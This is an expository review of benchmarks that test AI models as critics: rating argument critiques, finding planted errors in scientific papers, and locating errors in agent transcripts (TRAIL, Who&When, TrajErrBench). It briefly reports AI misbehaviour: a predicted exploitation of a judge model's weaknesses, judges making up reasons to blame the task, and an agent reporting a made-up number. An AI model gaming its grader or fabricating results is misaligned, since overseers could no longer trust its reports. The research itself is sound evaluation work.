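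In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues describe yet another version of the dataset, with 287 positions and 763 "human-written" critiques, but people wrote only 473 of the critiques in the 2025 version. The team may have released a selection from the larger dataset without the model-written critiques, or Dhoot and colleagues may have meant that people had rated the critiques. The distinction matters because a model couldn't gain by recognizing the style of language models if people had written all the critiques.

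Dhoot and colleagues used the dataset to check whether training models to avoid large risks with money and other resources also changed how well the models judged arguments. They found no measurable change in either of the two models for which they report results. Before the training, Gemma-4-12B had a weighted loss of 0.355 on 747 critiques and Gemma-4-31B had 0.318. These figures aren't comparable with the 2025 results, because Dhoot and colleagues had to write their own prompt for the seven ratings.

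The main score has also changed, and according to the research group Epoch AI, it is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. If the noise is independent of a critique's true quality, a correlation of 0.85 means that quality accounts for 0.85², or about 72 percent, of the variation in the ratings, and noise for the rest.

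Unlike the ranking loss, this correlation also compares critiques of different positions. It can therefore use positions that have only one critique, but it may reward a model more for recognizing styles. A model that gives low scores to everything that looks model-written would score better even on positions where all the critiques come from models.

Newer models are clearly better at the task. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking loss of 0.050, compared with 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model in 2025, although the two results may come from different sets of critiques. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index with 73.6 points, against an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA makes up 60 percent of the index, and tests of logical consistency and decision theory make up the rest. The best LMCA scores were well below 85, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin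 to reach the ceiling in about a year.

A model that can recognize the better of the two Aunt Dahlia critiques might still fail to come up with it. To test whether a model can write good critiques, Cooper and colleagues suggest having it write a new critique of a position that already has several rated ones. A judge model then receives the rating instructions, with the rated critiques as examples, and rates the new one. They describe the judge's ratings as fairly accurate, but give no figures in the announcement and don't yet include the results in the index. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that a model trained to get high ratings from such a judge would learn to exploit its weaknesses, much as the critics trained on human feedback learned to repeat their complaints.

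## Errors in scientific papers and the problem of false alarms

A scientific paper contains many statements that a reader can check, such as sums, equations and descriptions of earlier results. Researchers have therefore planted errors in papers and counted how many a critic finds. False alarms are harder to count because a published paper may also contain errors that nobody planted, and a complaint about a weak experiment is often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

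### 357 errors in 30 preprints

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They made three altered copies of each paper and kept one unaltered. Each altered copy had one error of each of four types, and over the three copies each type appeared once at each of three severities: subtle, clear and blatant. These are some of the subtle and blatant ones:

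| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | An estimate quoted from another paper changes from 14.3 to 16.5 percent | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | The abstract gives a ratio as 0.35, the body as 0.34 | 14 dwarf galaxies become 140 in the abstract |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | The exponent b − 1 becomes 1 − b |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract says a method's cost grows steeply, the body says it grows mildly |

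One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

A language model wrote the edits. A program then checked that each edit changed the text and that the paper still compiled, but it didn't check that the new text was wrong. Some of the published examples are doubtful. One edit removed "Schechter-like" from the description of a model, which made the sentence vaguer but left it true. Another changed the number of galaxies in one row of a table from 47,279 to 47,269. This was supposed to contradict the abstract's total of approximately 290,000, but that total is too rounded to reveal the change. A reviewer that misses such edits hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

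### What the twelve reviewers found

Zubeldia's team tested three models, each with two prompts: a one-sentence request for a referee report and instructions of almost 6,000 words on what to check and how. They also tested two versions of the coding agent Claude Code, three publicly available reviewers, and their own system, Skepthical. Skepthical downloads cited papers, checks calculations by running code, and combines models from three companies. The table gives some of the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

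| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% ± 6.2 | 76.7% ± 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% ± 6.6 | 81.1% ± 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% ± 6.0 | 63.9% ± 7.2 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0% ± 5.0 | 73.3% ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% ± 5.7 | 51.1% ± 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% ± 5.8 | 11.1% ± 5.8 |
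| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% ± 2.5 | 2.8% ± 1.9 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% ± 1.4 | 1.7% ± 1.7 |

The last two are small open models trained on review data. They found almost nothing, even in machine learning, the field their training data came from. Learning to write review-like text evidently doesn't teach a model to check a paper.

GPT-5.5's lead over Skepthical in machine learning is not statistically significant. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics is significant, but it depends on the prompt. With a third prompt, 471 words long, GPT-5.5 found 68.9 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1 percent in machine learning. Skepthical is ahead of that version by 1.7 and 0.6 points, well within the margin of error.

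Skepthical had a clearer advantage on citation errors in astrophysics. It found 46.7 percent of them, and no other system found more than 28.9 percent with any prompt. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers, as Skepthical did, but it never did so. In machine learning, several models did about as well as Skepthical without reading the cited papers, probably because their training covered that literature better.

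The totals weight every error equally, so a typo counts as much as an abstract that contradicts the paper. The severity levels don't reliably show how hard an error is to find. Among the general errors in machine learning, reviewers found 71 percent of the subtle ones, 45 percent of the clear ones and 81 percent of the blatant ones. The subtle ones included typos, which are easy to spot, while the clear ones included conflicts between a paper's methods and its results.

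Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, significance, the adequacy of the experiments and the overall quality of a review, because these have no clear right answer. They also left out missing controls. There is some evidence that AI reviewers find missing material especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions of information.

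Judge models did most of the grading in Zubeldia and colleagues' audit. Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had identified each planted error. In doubtful cases, one of the three judged again with the full paper. One of the researchers graded the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without seeing the votes and agreed with the judges on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The choice of judges could also affect the ranking. Leaving out Google's judge and counting ties as misses would have reduced Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt from 9.3 to 2.6 points in astrophysics.

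The team was also testing its own system on four types of error that match the system's four modules. However, they froze Skepthical the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they can't have tuned it to those papers. They also published the comparison with the shorter prompt, even though it removes most of Skepthical's lead in astrophysics.

### Models that find "clear errors" in most articles

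A detection rate measures recall, so a reviewer can raise it by complaining more. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, shows how readily some models complain. Thelwall gave three open models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained any clear errors in its research methods, telling the models not to mention potential errors they were unsure about.

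All three models reported clear errors in most of the articles. Across all journals combined, 80 percent of DeepSeek R1's usable answers were yes, compared with 89 percent for GPT-OSS and 99 percent for Gemma 3. The answer depended more on the model than on the journal, since Gemma 3's rate was at least 97 percent in every journal.

Thelwall checked some of these claims by hand. Some were wrong, and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Across 30 articles, two claims of a serious error were plausible, but both were too complex to settle. The check was informal, and many of the articles may have faults, but it doesn't support the idea that almost all of them have clear ones.

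If someone planted an error in every article and asked Gemma the same question, its recall would be about 99 percent even if it never detected a planted error. Requiring the critic to identify the error prevents this, but a longer list of complaints is still more likely to include the planted error, so the benchmark also has to check for false alarms.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

The audit's unaltered copies served this purpose. They weren't necessarily free of errors, so the team couldn't treat every complaint about them as false, which is largely what the test with planted plot holes did. Instead, they judged the complaints in three steps:

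1. GPT-4.1 picks out the definite complaints in each review, leaves out tentative ones, and sorts them into the four types.
2. For a complaint about a citation, two judge models read the cited paper. For one about numbers, a program redoes the calculation. Skepthical's mathematics module checks the mathematical complaints, and three judge models read the paper to assess the general ones.
3. Each complaint ends up as confirmed, false or ambiguous. The false-alarm rate is the share of complaints that are false.

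By this measure, Skepthical's rate was 2.8 percent in astrophysics and 4.0 percent in machine learning. GPT-5.5's rates were 3.4 and 13.0 percent with the detailed prompt, and 8.7 and 9.2 percent with the one-sentence prompt. In astrophysics, all twelve reviewers were below 9 percent except the two small open models, which had the highest rates. In machine learning, the three models with the detailed prompt ranged from 11.5 to 22.7 percent.

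These figures are the best argument for Skepthical. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found about as many errors as Skepthical did, but 17.1 percent of its complaints about unaltered astrophysics papers were false, as were 21.4 percent of its complaints about unaltered machine learning papers.

However, a model can raise fewer false alarms and still have a higher false-alarm rate. On the machine-learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 complaints (9%) were false with the one-sentence prompt, compared with 9 of 69 (13%) with the detailed one. The rate rose because the detailed prompt mainly eliminated general complaints, which were rarely false.

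The verdicts on false alarms are less certain than those on detection. When judges decided whether a review had identified a planted error, the correlation between any two of them was at least 0.90. When they decided whether a general complaint was false, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.58, and Cohen's kappa was almost the same. The researchers didn't check any of the false-alarm verdicts by hand.

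Mathematical complaints account for half of all the false alarms, and the module that judged them is part of Skepthical. It may therefore have helped to write some of the complaints it was checking, whereas it had no such connection with the other reviewers' complaints. The module also wasn't especially good at finding errors, as its own section identified only 7 of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics, compared with 31 for Skepthical's reviews. It may be a better judge than this suggests, because checking a specific complaint is easier than searching a whole paper. An independent judge still needs to confirm Skepthical's low false-alarm rate.

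### Errors that undermine a paper's claims

Most of the audit's errors would not change what a paper concludes. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted only errors that were supposed to invalidate one of a paper's main claims. They used papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference and built the benchmark as follows:

1. A language model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, lists the paper's main claims.
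2. For each claim, it alters one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermines the claim.
3. A fresh copy of the same model discards errors that are invalid or too easy.
4. Another copy searches the altered paper, and the team discards any error that it finds.

Only 39 percent of Gemini's errors and 7 percent of GPT-5's survived. After removing papers that no longer compiled, the team kept one error per paper from each model, 713 in total. Human annotators reviewed 118 of them and judged 110 valid. Most of the other eight restated a limitation or simplification already in the paper.

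The critic returns up to 10 passages, starting with the one most likely to contain a serious error, and succeeds if any of them matches the planted error. GPT-5 succeeded in 39.1 percent of cases, DeepSeek in 35.2 percent and Gemini in 19.8 percent. The filtering removed the errors that a strong model found easily, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many real errors a model would catch. They are from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

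The scoring ignores the other passages that the critic returned. GPT-5 returned about 8.5 per paper on average, and Gemini only 3.8. Dividing these averages by the success rates gives about 22 passages for each paper in which GPT-5 found the error and about 19 for Gemini. For the other three models, the figure was between 20 and 25. GPT-5 found the error in twice as many papers as Gemini, but someone checking its output would have to read slightly more passages for each error found. Some of those passages may have pointed to real flaws that nobody planted, but Xi and colleagues don't say how many.

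*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) estimated precision and used natural errors instead of planted ones. It tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a comment explaining the mistake. A model could report up to five problems per paper, and a paper counted as a match if two judge models agreed that one of those problems matched the authors' explanation. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a match in 48.2 percent of the papers.

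The two judges differed greatly. The o3 critic would have scored 50.2 percent with the o3 judge alone and 80.4 percent with the Gemini judge alone. In one case, the authors had admitted an error in equation 13, and a critic had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. The Gemini judge treated these as very likely the same equation.

The o3 critic's precision of 29.5 percent seems to conflict with the audit's finding that only a few percent of most reviewers' complaints are false, but the two studies used different models and papers and treated doubtful complaints differently. Zhang and Abernethy counted a problem as real only if both judges accepted it, so a doubtful complaint lowered the score. In the audit, a doubtful complaint was classed as ambiguous and didn't count as a false alarm. A critic that made only debatable complaints would therefore have very low precision by Zhang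 and Abernethy's measure but no false alarms in the audit.

### Factual and subjective complaints in real reviews

Human reviewers also mix facts with opinions, often in the same sentence. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They used a language model to split review comments from two machine-learning conferences into single claims, and collected 800. Another model classified 444 of these as factual, meaning the contents of the reviewed paper could settle them, and 356 as subjective, meaning they were recommendations or judgments about something like novelty or significance.

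A factual claim gets one of four labels: "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not determined". One example of a factual claim is that a paper lacks an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. If the paper has such a study, the claim is "not supported". A claim that a method beats all its rivals is "partially supported" if the method beats only most of them.

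Separating factual claims from subjective ones didn't make them easier to label. Two models labeled every claim, and a person settled their disagreements. When the models used the authors' replies as evidence, they disagreed on 41 percent of the factual claims and 38 percent of the subjective ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether a paper compares its method with a particular rival, for example, is a factual question, but answering it may require searching the whole paper and its appendices.

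The source of evidence made a much bigger difference. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues labeled the 800 claims once from the authors' replies to the reviewers and once from the paper itself. The two labels matched for only 175 claims (21.9 percent). Chance would produce 20.4 percent agreement, given how often each label occurs in the two sets, so kappa is about 0.02. The team released the 175 matching claims as a more reliable subset, but with agreement this low, most of the matches could be coincidences.

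The two sets may differ partly because authors can concede a point to please a reviewer or dispute one that is correct. The labels also fit complaints about omissions badly. If a reviewer correctly says that an experiment is missing, the paper may have no passage that confirms it, so the claim can end up as "not determined". That label covers 359 of the 800 claims in the set based on the papers, but only 84 in the set based on the replies.

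Two people also labeled 300 of the claims by hand. They agreed closely with each other (kappa of about 0.96), and the automated labels matched theirs 90.3 percent of the time. The paper describes these automated labels as the ones based on the manuscripts, but only 38 of the 300 are "not determined", which is much closer to the proportion in the labels based on replies. The check is therefore probably weak evidence about the accuracy of the labels based on manuscripts. No model matched more than 38 percent of the human labels, while answering "partially supported" every time would have matched 36 percent.

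### Matching one expert out of several

When several experts review the same paper, they often list different weaknesses, so a benchmark has to decide which list a critic should match. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rating*, compare the critic with each reviewer separately and keep the best result. They call this Max-Recall. Suppose there are K reviewers, reviewer k made n_k points, and a judge model finds a match in the AI's review for m_k of them. Then

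$$\text{Max-Recall} = \max\left(\frac{m_1}{n_1}, \frac{m_2}{n_2}, \ldots, \frac{m_K}{n_K}\right)$$

The reasoning is that no single expert would make all the reviewers' points, so an AI review should be good enough if it covers what one expert said. For precision, a point counts as correct if it matches one made by any reviewer.

Max-Recall doesn't penalize a critic for taking one expert's side, but it gives short reviews a lot of influence. Suppose three reviewers list 2, 6 and 8 weaknesses, all different. One AI review makes both of the first reviewer's points and one of the third's. Its Max-Recall is 2/2, or 100 percent, although it covers only 3 of the 16 weaknesses. A second AI review makes three of the second reviewer's points and four of the third's, so it covers 7 of the 16, but its Max-Recall is only 50 percent (3/6 or 4/8). The rule would be fairer if it gave some credit for the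 other reviewers' points or required the review it picks to have a minimum number of points.

When identifying weaknesses in 1,000 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Max-Recall, 0.46, with a precision of 0.23. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance, with a Max-Recall of 0.36 and a precision of 0.31. No system had a higher precision than that, so most of the weaknesses the models reported matched nothing in the human reviews. Some of these were presumably valid points missing from the reference list, a problem that also affected the summaries. The study does not score one human reviewer against the others in a comparable way, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between experts.

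The general-purpose models with higher Max-Recall on weaknesses tended to make smaller errors in predicting the reviewers' scores (a correlation of −0.78). Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model needs to notice what experts notice to score papers as they do. But both measures compare the models with the same reviewers, so the correlation can't show that the models' criticisms were correct.

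The team also removed many of the papers on which experts disagreed most. They kept only confident reviews and excluded any paper whose scores had a variance above 1.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 8, which range from just below the acceptance threshold to a clear acceptance, would exclude a paper. Reviewers who give similar scores can still list different weaknesses, so Max-Recall still has some disagreement to handle, but the benchmark doesn't test it on the most disputed papers.

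## Locating errors in agent transcripts

An agent is a language model that works through a task by searching the web, running code or using other tools. A reader can find the flaws in a scientific paper by reading it, but an agent can make mistakes that don't appear in its final result. The transcript records all of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A checker may be able to verify the final result, but it can't identify which steps were good.

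Suppose a user asks an agent how much a museum's annual visitor numbers rose between 2022 and 2024. The correct answer is 30,000. The agent takes five steps:

1. It searches for the museum's annual reports.
2. It opens the 2023 report by mistake and records 225,000 visitors for 2024.
3. It notices the date, opens the 2024 report and corrects the figure to 240,000.
4. It can't find the 2022 report, so it takes the figure of 210,000 from a travel blog that gives no source.
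5. It subtracts and answers 30,000.

This transcript would pass a check against an answer key. The agent repaired its mistake in step 2, but in step 4 it was lucky that the blog was right. If the blog had said 200,000, the same steps would have led to a wrong answer of 40,000. An agent can also fail after sound steps, for example because the museum misprinted a figure in its own report.

Which steps count as errors in this transcript depends on the question being asked. A list of all errors would include steps 2 and 4, while a list of harmful errors would include only step 4. Someone looking for the cause of a failure would ignore this transcript, but if the blog had been wrong, they would choose step 4.

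Repaired errors are common in real transcripts. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators examined 50 failed transcripts and found 381 errors, or 7.6 per transcript. The agent later repaired 62 percent of the 331 errors that weren't the main cause of the failure. Another 7 percent were harmless. In one case, the agent counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count. These shares are approximate. *TRAJDEBUG* describes the labels as unanimous but reports a kappa of only 0.38 for what became of each error, so the annotators can't have agreed on all 331.

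### TRAIL's 841 errors

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tried to list every error in 148 transcripts. Most came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, and 31 came from SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. The transcripts consist of 1,987 spans, each recording one unit of work, such as a call to a model or a tool. Annotators found 841 errors in 575 of the spans.

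The errors are natural, although the team encouraged some of them by giving the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on how much text it could print. There are more than 20 categories of error in three groups:

- Reasoning errors include invented facts, poor searches, misread results, badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions.
- System errors include missing permissions, timeouts and limits on how often an agent may use a service.
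- Planning errors include forgetting earlier information, drifting away from the goal and "resource abuse", which means repeating tool calls needlessly.

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42 percent of the errors in TRAIL. Annotators rated each error's impact and classed about 44 percent of output-generation errors as low-impact. A critic can therefore miss many of TRAIL's errors without missing many important ones.

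Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labeled the transcripts. They spent 30 to 40 minutes on each one, and machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds. Nobody checked information from outside the transcripts, so a false claim that an agent copied from a website might not be labeled as an error. Finding such errors would take the kind of expert research that went into DeepFact.

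Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators based on 63 transcripts. But the figures in their appendix are revision rates. Reviewers changed 5.6 percent of 444 spans in coding transcripts and 5.3 percent of 697 spans in GAIA transcripts. A reviewer who leaves a label alone might not have chosen it independently. The rates also look low partly because most spans have no error to label. If 29 percent of the reviewed spans contained an error, as in the whole benchmark, the total of about 62 changes amounts to roughly one for every five spans with an error.

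### The right place and the right category

TRAIL's strictest measure is joint accuracy, which gives credit only when a critic reports both the right span and the right category. Suppose the annotators marked a formatting error in span 4 and resource abuse in span 9. A critic that reports a formatting error in span 5 and a failure to follow instructions in span 9 has found one of the two spans, but its joint accuracy is zero.

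The best model at release was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a joint accuracy of 18.3 percent on GAIA and 5.0 percent on the coding transcripts. Deshpande and colleagues' headline figure of 11 percent is the average of these two scores. Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL* rounds the same average to 12. The average gives the 31 coding transcripts as much weight as all the GAIA transcripts combined. If every transcript counted equally, the score would be about 15.5 percent.

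Gemini did much better when scored only on where the errors were, reaching 54.6 percent on GAIA and 23.8 percent on coding. Length was one obstacle. The average coding transcript had more than 600,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and three of the eight models couldn't process the coding transcripts at all.

Critics may lose some points because the labels are inconsistent. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym et al., 2026) describes a transcript in which an agent repeatedly gave invalid arguments to a tool for scrolling down a page. The annotators placed the error in the tool's span for two steps, then in the span of the model that wrote the call for the next two. A critic that always placed the error in the model's span would match only two of the four labels.

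Madvil and colleagues also found overlapping error categories. One agent answered from memory when it was supposed to search, and the annotators labeled this both a deviation from the goal and a failure to follow instructions. In another transcript, the agent searched twice with real queries, sensibly simplifying the second after the first failed, but an annotator complained of repeated searches with empty queries.

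Exact matching also gives no credit for a near miss. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, on finding a labeled step in 143 TRAIL transcripts. GPT-4o came within two steps in 18 percent of the transcripts but never named the exact one. Always guessing the middle step would have identified the exact step in 10 percent of the GAIA transcripts and 3 percent of the coding ones.

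### Higher scores in 2026, measured in two ways

In 2026, two teams reported much higher scores with systems that read a transcript in pieces. The system from Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, judges each span separately, then looks for problems that appear only across many spans, such as repeated calls. Another model maps the findings to TRAIL's categories.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sauron, a system that searches for each category of error in turn, retrieving small parts of the transcript as needed. A separate step checks each claim against the passage it cites, and Sauron reports only spans that support a verified claim.

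| Critic | GAIA | Coding | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole transcript at once | 14.6% | 1.4% | Errors the critic reported |
| Deepchecks system with GPT-5.4 | 61.6% | 63.8% | Errors the critic reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole transcript at once | 22% | 4% | Errors the annotators labeled |
| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 10% | Errors the annotators labeled |

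The last column can't be used to rank the two systems. Both teams call their measure TRAIL's joint accuracy, but Madvil and colleagues define it as a form of precision, and Sanayei and colleagues define it as a form of recall. Suppose annotators labeled eight errors and a critic reports four, three of which match in place and category. Its joint accuracy is 75 percent by the first definition and 38 percent by the second. Deepchecks scored 63.8 percent on coding, but it could still have missed most of the labeled errors there.

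Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. On GAIA, reading the transcript in pieces doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and roughly quadrupled GPT-5.4's. Newer models that read everything at once scored about as low as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025, which suggests that the reading method mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4 still couldn't read 23 percent of the coding transcripts at once because they were too long.

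Running Sauron on the whole benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $841, compared with $405 for a single reading by the same model. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron cost $202 and beat Sol's single reading on every measure.

Sauron did far better on planted errors than on natural ones. Sanayei and colleagues inserted errors into 637 transcripts of a personal assistant's work and paired each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the clean versions. On TRAIL, which contains natural errors, it found 73 percent of the labeled error locations in GAIA transcripts and 43 percent in coding transcripts. Part of the gap arises because Sauron only had to detect the planted errors, not find their exact locations. Even so, the result on planted errors alone would lead a developer to expect too much of Sauron.

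### Errors that TRAIL's annotators may have missed

An error that a critic reports may be real even if it is missing from the benchmark's labels, as earlier benchmarks for summaries and factual claims showed. *AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025) tests a system of the same name on TRAIL. The team works at FutureAGI, which sells the system. AgentCompass had a joint accuracy of 23.9 percent on GAIA and 5.1 percent on coding, slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team reviewed the reports counted as false alarms by hand and concluded that "a significant portion" were valid errors missing from the labels.

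Kartik and colleagues don't say how many false alarms they reviewed or what share were valid, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their published examples are mixed. In one, an agent reported a made-up number after its helper had failed to find the real one. They summarize TRAIL's labels for that transcript as a poor web search, so TRAIL seems to have missed the made-up number. In another, the coding agent printed 1,000 characters when the limit was 500. TRAIL had already labeled this a failure to follow instructions. AgentCompass reported it as a security risk, which is a different and doubtful judgment of its severity.

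Other disagreements depend on what a benchmark counts as an error. AgentCompass flagged an agent for ignoring error messages over ten consecutive steps, while TRAIL's annotators had marked the faulty calls instead. Sanayei and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement when they reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron's judgments of the personal assistant's work differed from human labels. Of these, 62 were disputes over how to read a requirement, and only three were over what the evidence showed.

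On GAIA, AgentCompass's overall quality scores correlated at 0.43 with the annotators' scores, compared with 0.74 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kartik and colleagues also explain this weak result by the errors missing from the human annotations, and call a moderate correlation "expected and even desirable" in a more rigorous system. This argument could excuse almost any disagreement with people. To test it, independent annotators would have to judge the extra errors AgentCompass reported, mixed with some known to be false, without knowing the source of each.

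### The earliest cause of a failure

A developer who wants to fix an agent may only need to know which step made the task fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, the critic has to name the responsible agent and step.

The label rests on a counterfactual, or a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A step is a decisive error if correcting it, while leaving all the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. When there are several, the label goes to the earliest:

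$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Y(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}$$

Here τ is the transcript, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is what it would have been with step t corrected, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds.

Qi and colleagues used the same definition for TrajErrBench, a benchmark of 486 failed transcripts. In one, an airline customer wants to change two flights and perhaps upgrade to business class for no more than $200. At step 13, the agent leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules require the same class on both. The booking system then charges for two business-class seats, the payment fails, and the agent tries other payment methods before handing the customer over to a person.

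The annotators chose step 25 because dropping the upgrade would have removed the reason for the failed payments, while correcting the fee would have left the impossible upgrade in place. This is convincing, but they judged it from reading the transcript and didn't test it by correcting the step and running the agent again.

A rerun would first require deciding what happens after the correction. Qi and colleagues let the rest of the transcript "unfold correctly". Taken literally, this makes even a harmless early mistake decisive, because a task will succeed if everything afterward goes right. In the airline case, the label would move back to step 9, where the agent ignored the customer's preferred hours but soon found a suitable flight.

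If the agent continues as usual after a correction, it may repeat the mistake or make a new one, so the result is a success rate over several reruns. If it succeeds in two of ten reruns after a correction at step 13, and in seven of ten after one at step 25, someone still has to decide how large an improvement makes an error decisive. TrajErrBench avoids these problems by having annotators ignore mistakes that the agent repaired or that didn't affect the outcome, then choose the earliest one left. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the annotators' view of what affected the outcome.

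Running code can give a judge better evidence. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an AI judge that could run code and tests decided whether failures were the agent's fault or came from a defective task. The best version of the judge agreed closely with people (a kappa of 0.83), although not every model benefited from running code. Weaker judges tended to make up reasons to blame the task instead of the agent. Deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault is easier than identifying which step caused the failure.

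### How far annotators and models agree on the cause

Three experts labeled Who&When and resolved their disagreements over rounds of discussion. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. When the benchmark was released, the best method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5 percent of cases, but the step where the error occurred in only 14.2 percent.

Models had improved by 2026. Qi and colleagues gave each model a whole transcript and asked it to identify the critical step. On Who&When, Claude Opus 4.6 found that step in 47 percent of transcripts from automatically generated systems and 28 percent of those from hand-built systems. Transcripts from the automatically generated systems averaged fewer than nine steps, while those from the hand-built systems were much longer.

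TrajErrBench combines 400 customer-service transcripts and 86 coding transcripts. Three annotators labeled each transcript, and a label needed votes from two of them. TrajDebug, the team's system, lists errors, identifies which ones the agent repaired, and then chooses a cause from the unrepaired ones.

| | Customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 29.3 | 119.7 |
| Annotator agreement on the critical step (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.67 |
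| Best score from a single prompt | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| TrajDebug's score | 52.8% | 24.4% |

The agreement on coding is overstated because the team calculated kappa only after dropping 24 of the 110 coding transcripts it had labeled, those on which all three annotators had chosen different steps. On the remaining 86, two annotators chose the same step 66.7 percent of the time. Including the 24 lowers this to about 52 percent. The benchmark also leaves out these 24 transcripts, which contain the most disputed failures.

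Even an imperfect guess at why it failed can help an agent. Qi and colleagues had the model GLM-5.1 retry failed tasks with feedback based on TrajDebug's diagnosis. Success rose from 78 to 90 percent on airline tasks and from 72 to 81 percent on 100 coding tasks. But feedback from an ordinary prompt asking for the critical error raised the rates to 88 and 80 percent. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether finding the exact step is worth the extra work.

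### Annotators who saw suggestions and outcomes

The kappa of 0.91 is also probably higher than it would have been if the annotators had worked independently, because they all read the same suggestions. Before they started, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had each suggested a critical step, and annotators saw all three suggestions. Both the models and the annotators had the task's requirements and information about how the agent had failed, including details of the failed tests for coding tasks.

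Qi and colleagues compared the suggestions with the final labels to see how much influence they might have had. The same three models later took the benchmark as critics, without the suggestions or the details of the failure:

| Matches with the final label | Customer service: suggestion | Customer service: as critic | Coding: suggestion | Coding: as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 52.5% | 31.4% | 17.4% |
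| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 45.3% | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 10.5% |

The annotators didn't copy one favorite model, since Gemini's suggestions matched the labels most often for customer service and least often for coding. GPT-5.4 had the most matches on coding but the lowest score of the three as a critic, so influence on the labels didn't guarantee a good score. The annotators may still have tended to choose among the three suggested steps and overlook any other. To measure this, the team would need some labels from people who had seen no suggestions.

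The gaps between the suggestions and the critics' answers are also large. Details of the failed tests probably helped the models that made the suggestions a great deal, and long transcripts had to be cut short for the critics. Some of the gap may also come from annotators following the suggestions. Critics must match labels that people made with much more information. That is a fair test of diagnosing a failure from the transcript alone, but a low score doesn't mean that a model would do badly if it had the test results.

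### TELBench and research agents

Model suggestions had an even larger role in TELBench, a benchmark of research-agent transcripts that Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* They ran three models in two agent systems on 465 tasks, which gave 2,790 transcripts, and divided these into spans that each cover one small goal, such as finding candidates or checking a source.

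Two language models from different companies proposed errors in each transcript, so that as few as possible would be missed. Two experts from a pool of seven then reviewed and corrected the proposals and added errors the models had missed. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on the project, which comes to at least 45 minutes of combined expert time per transcript.

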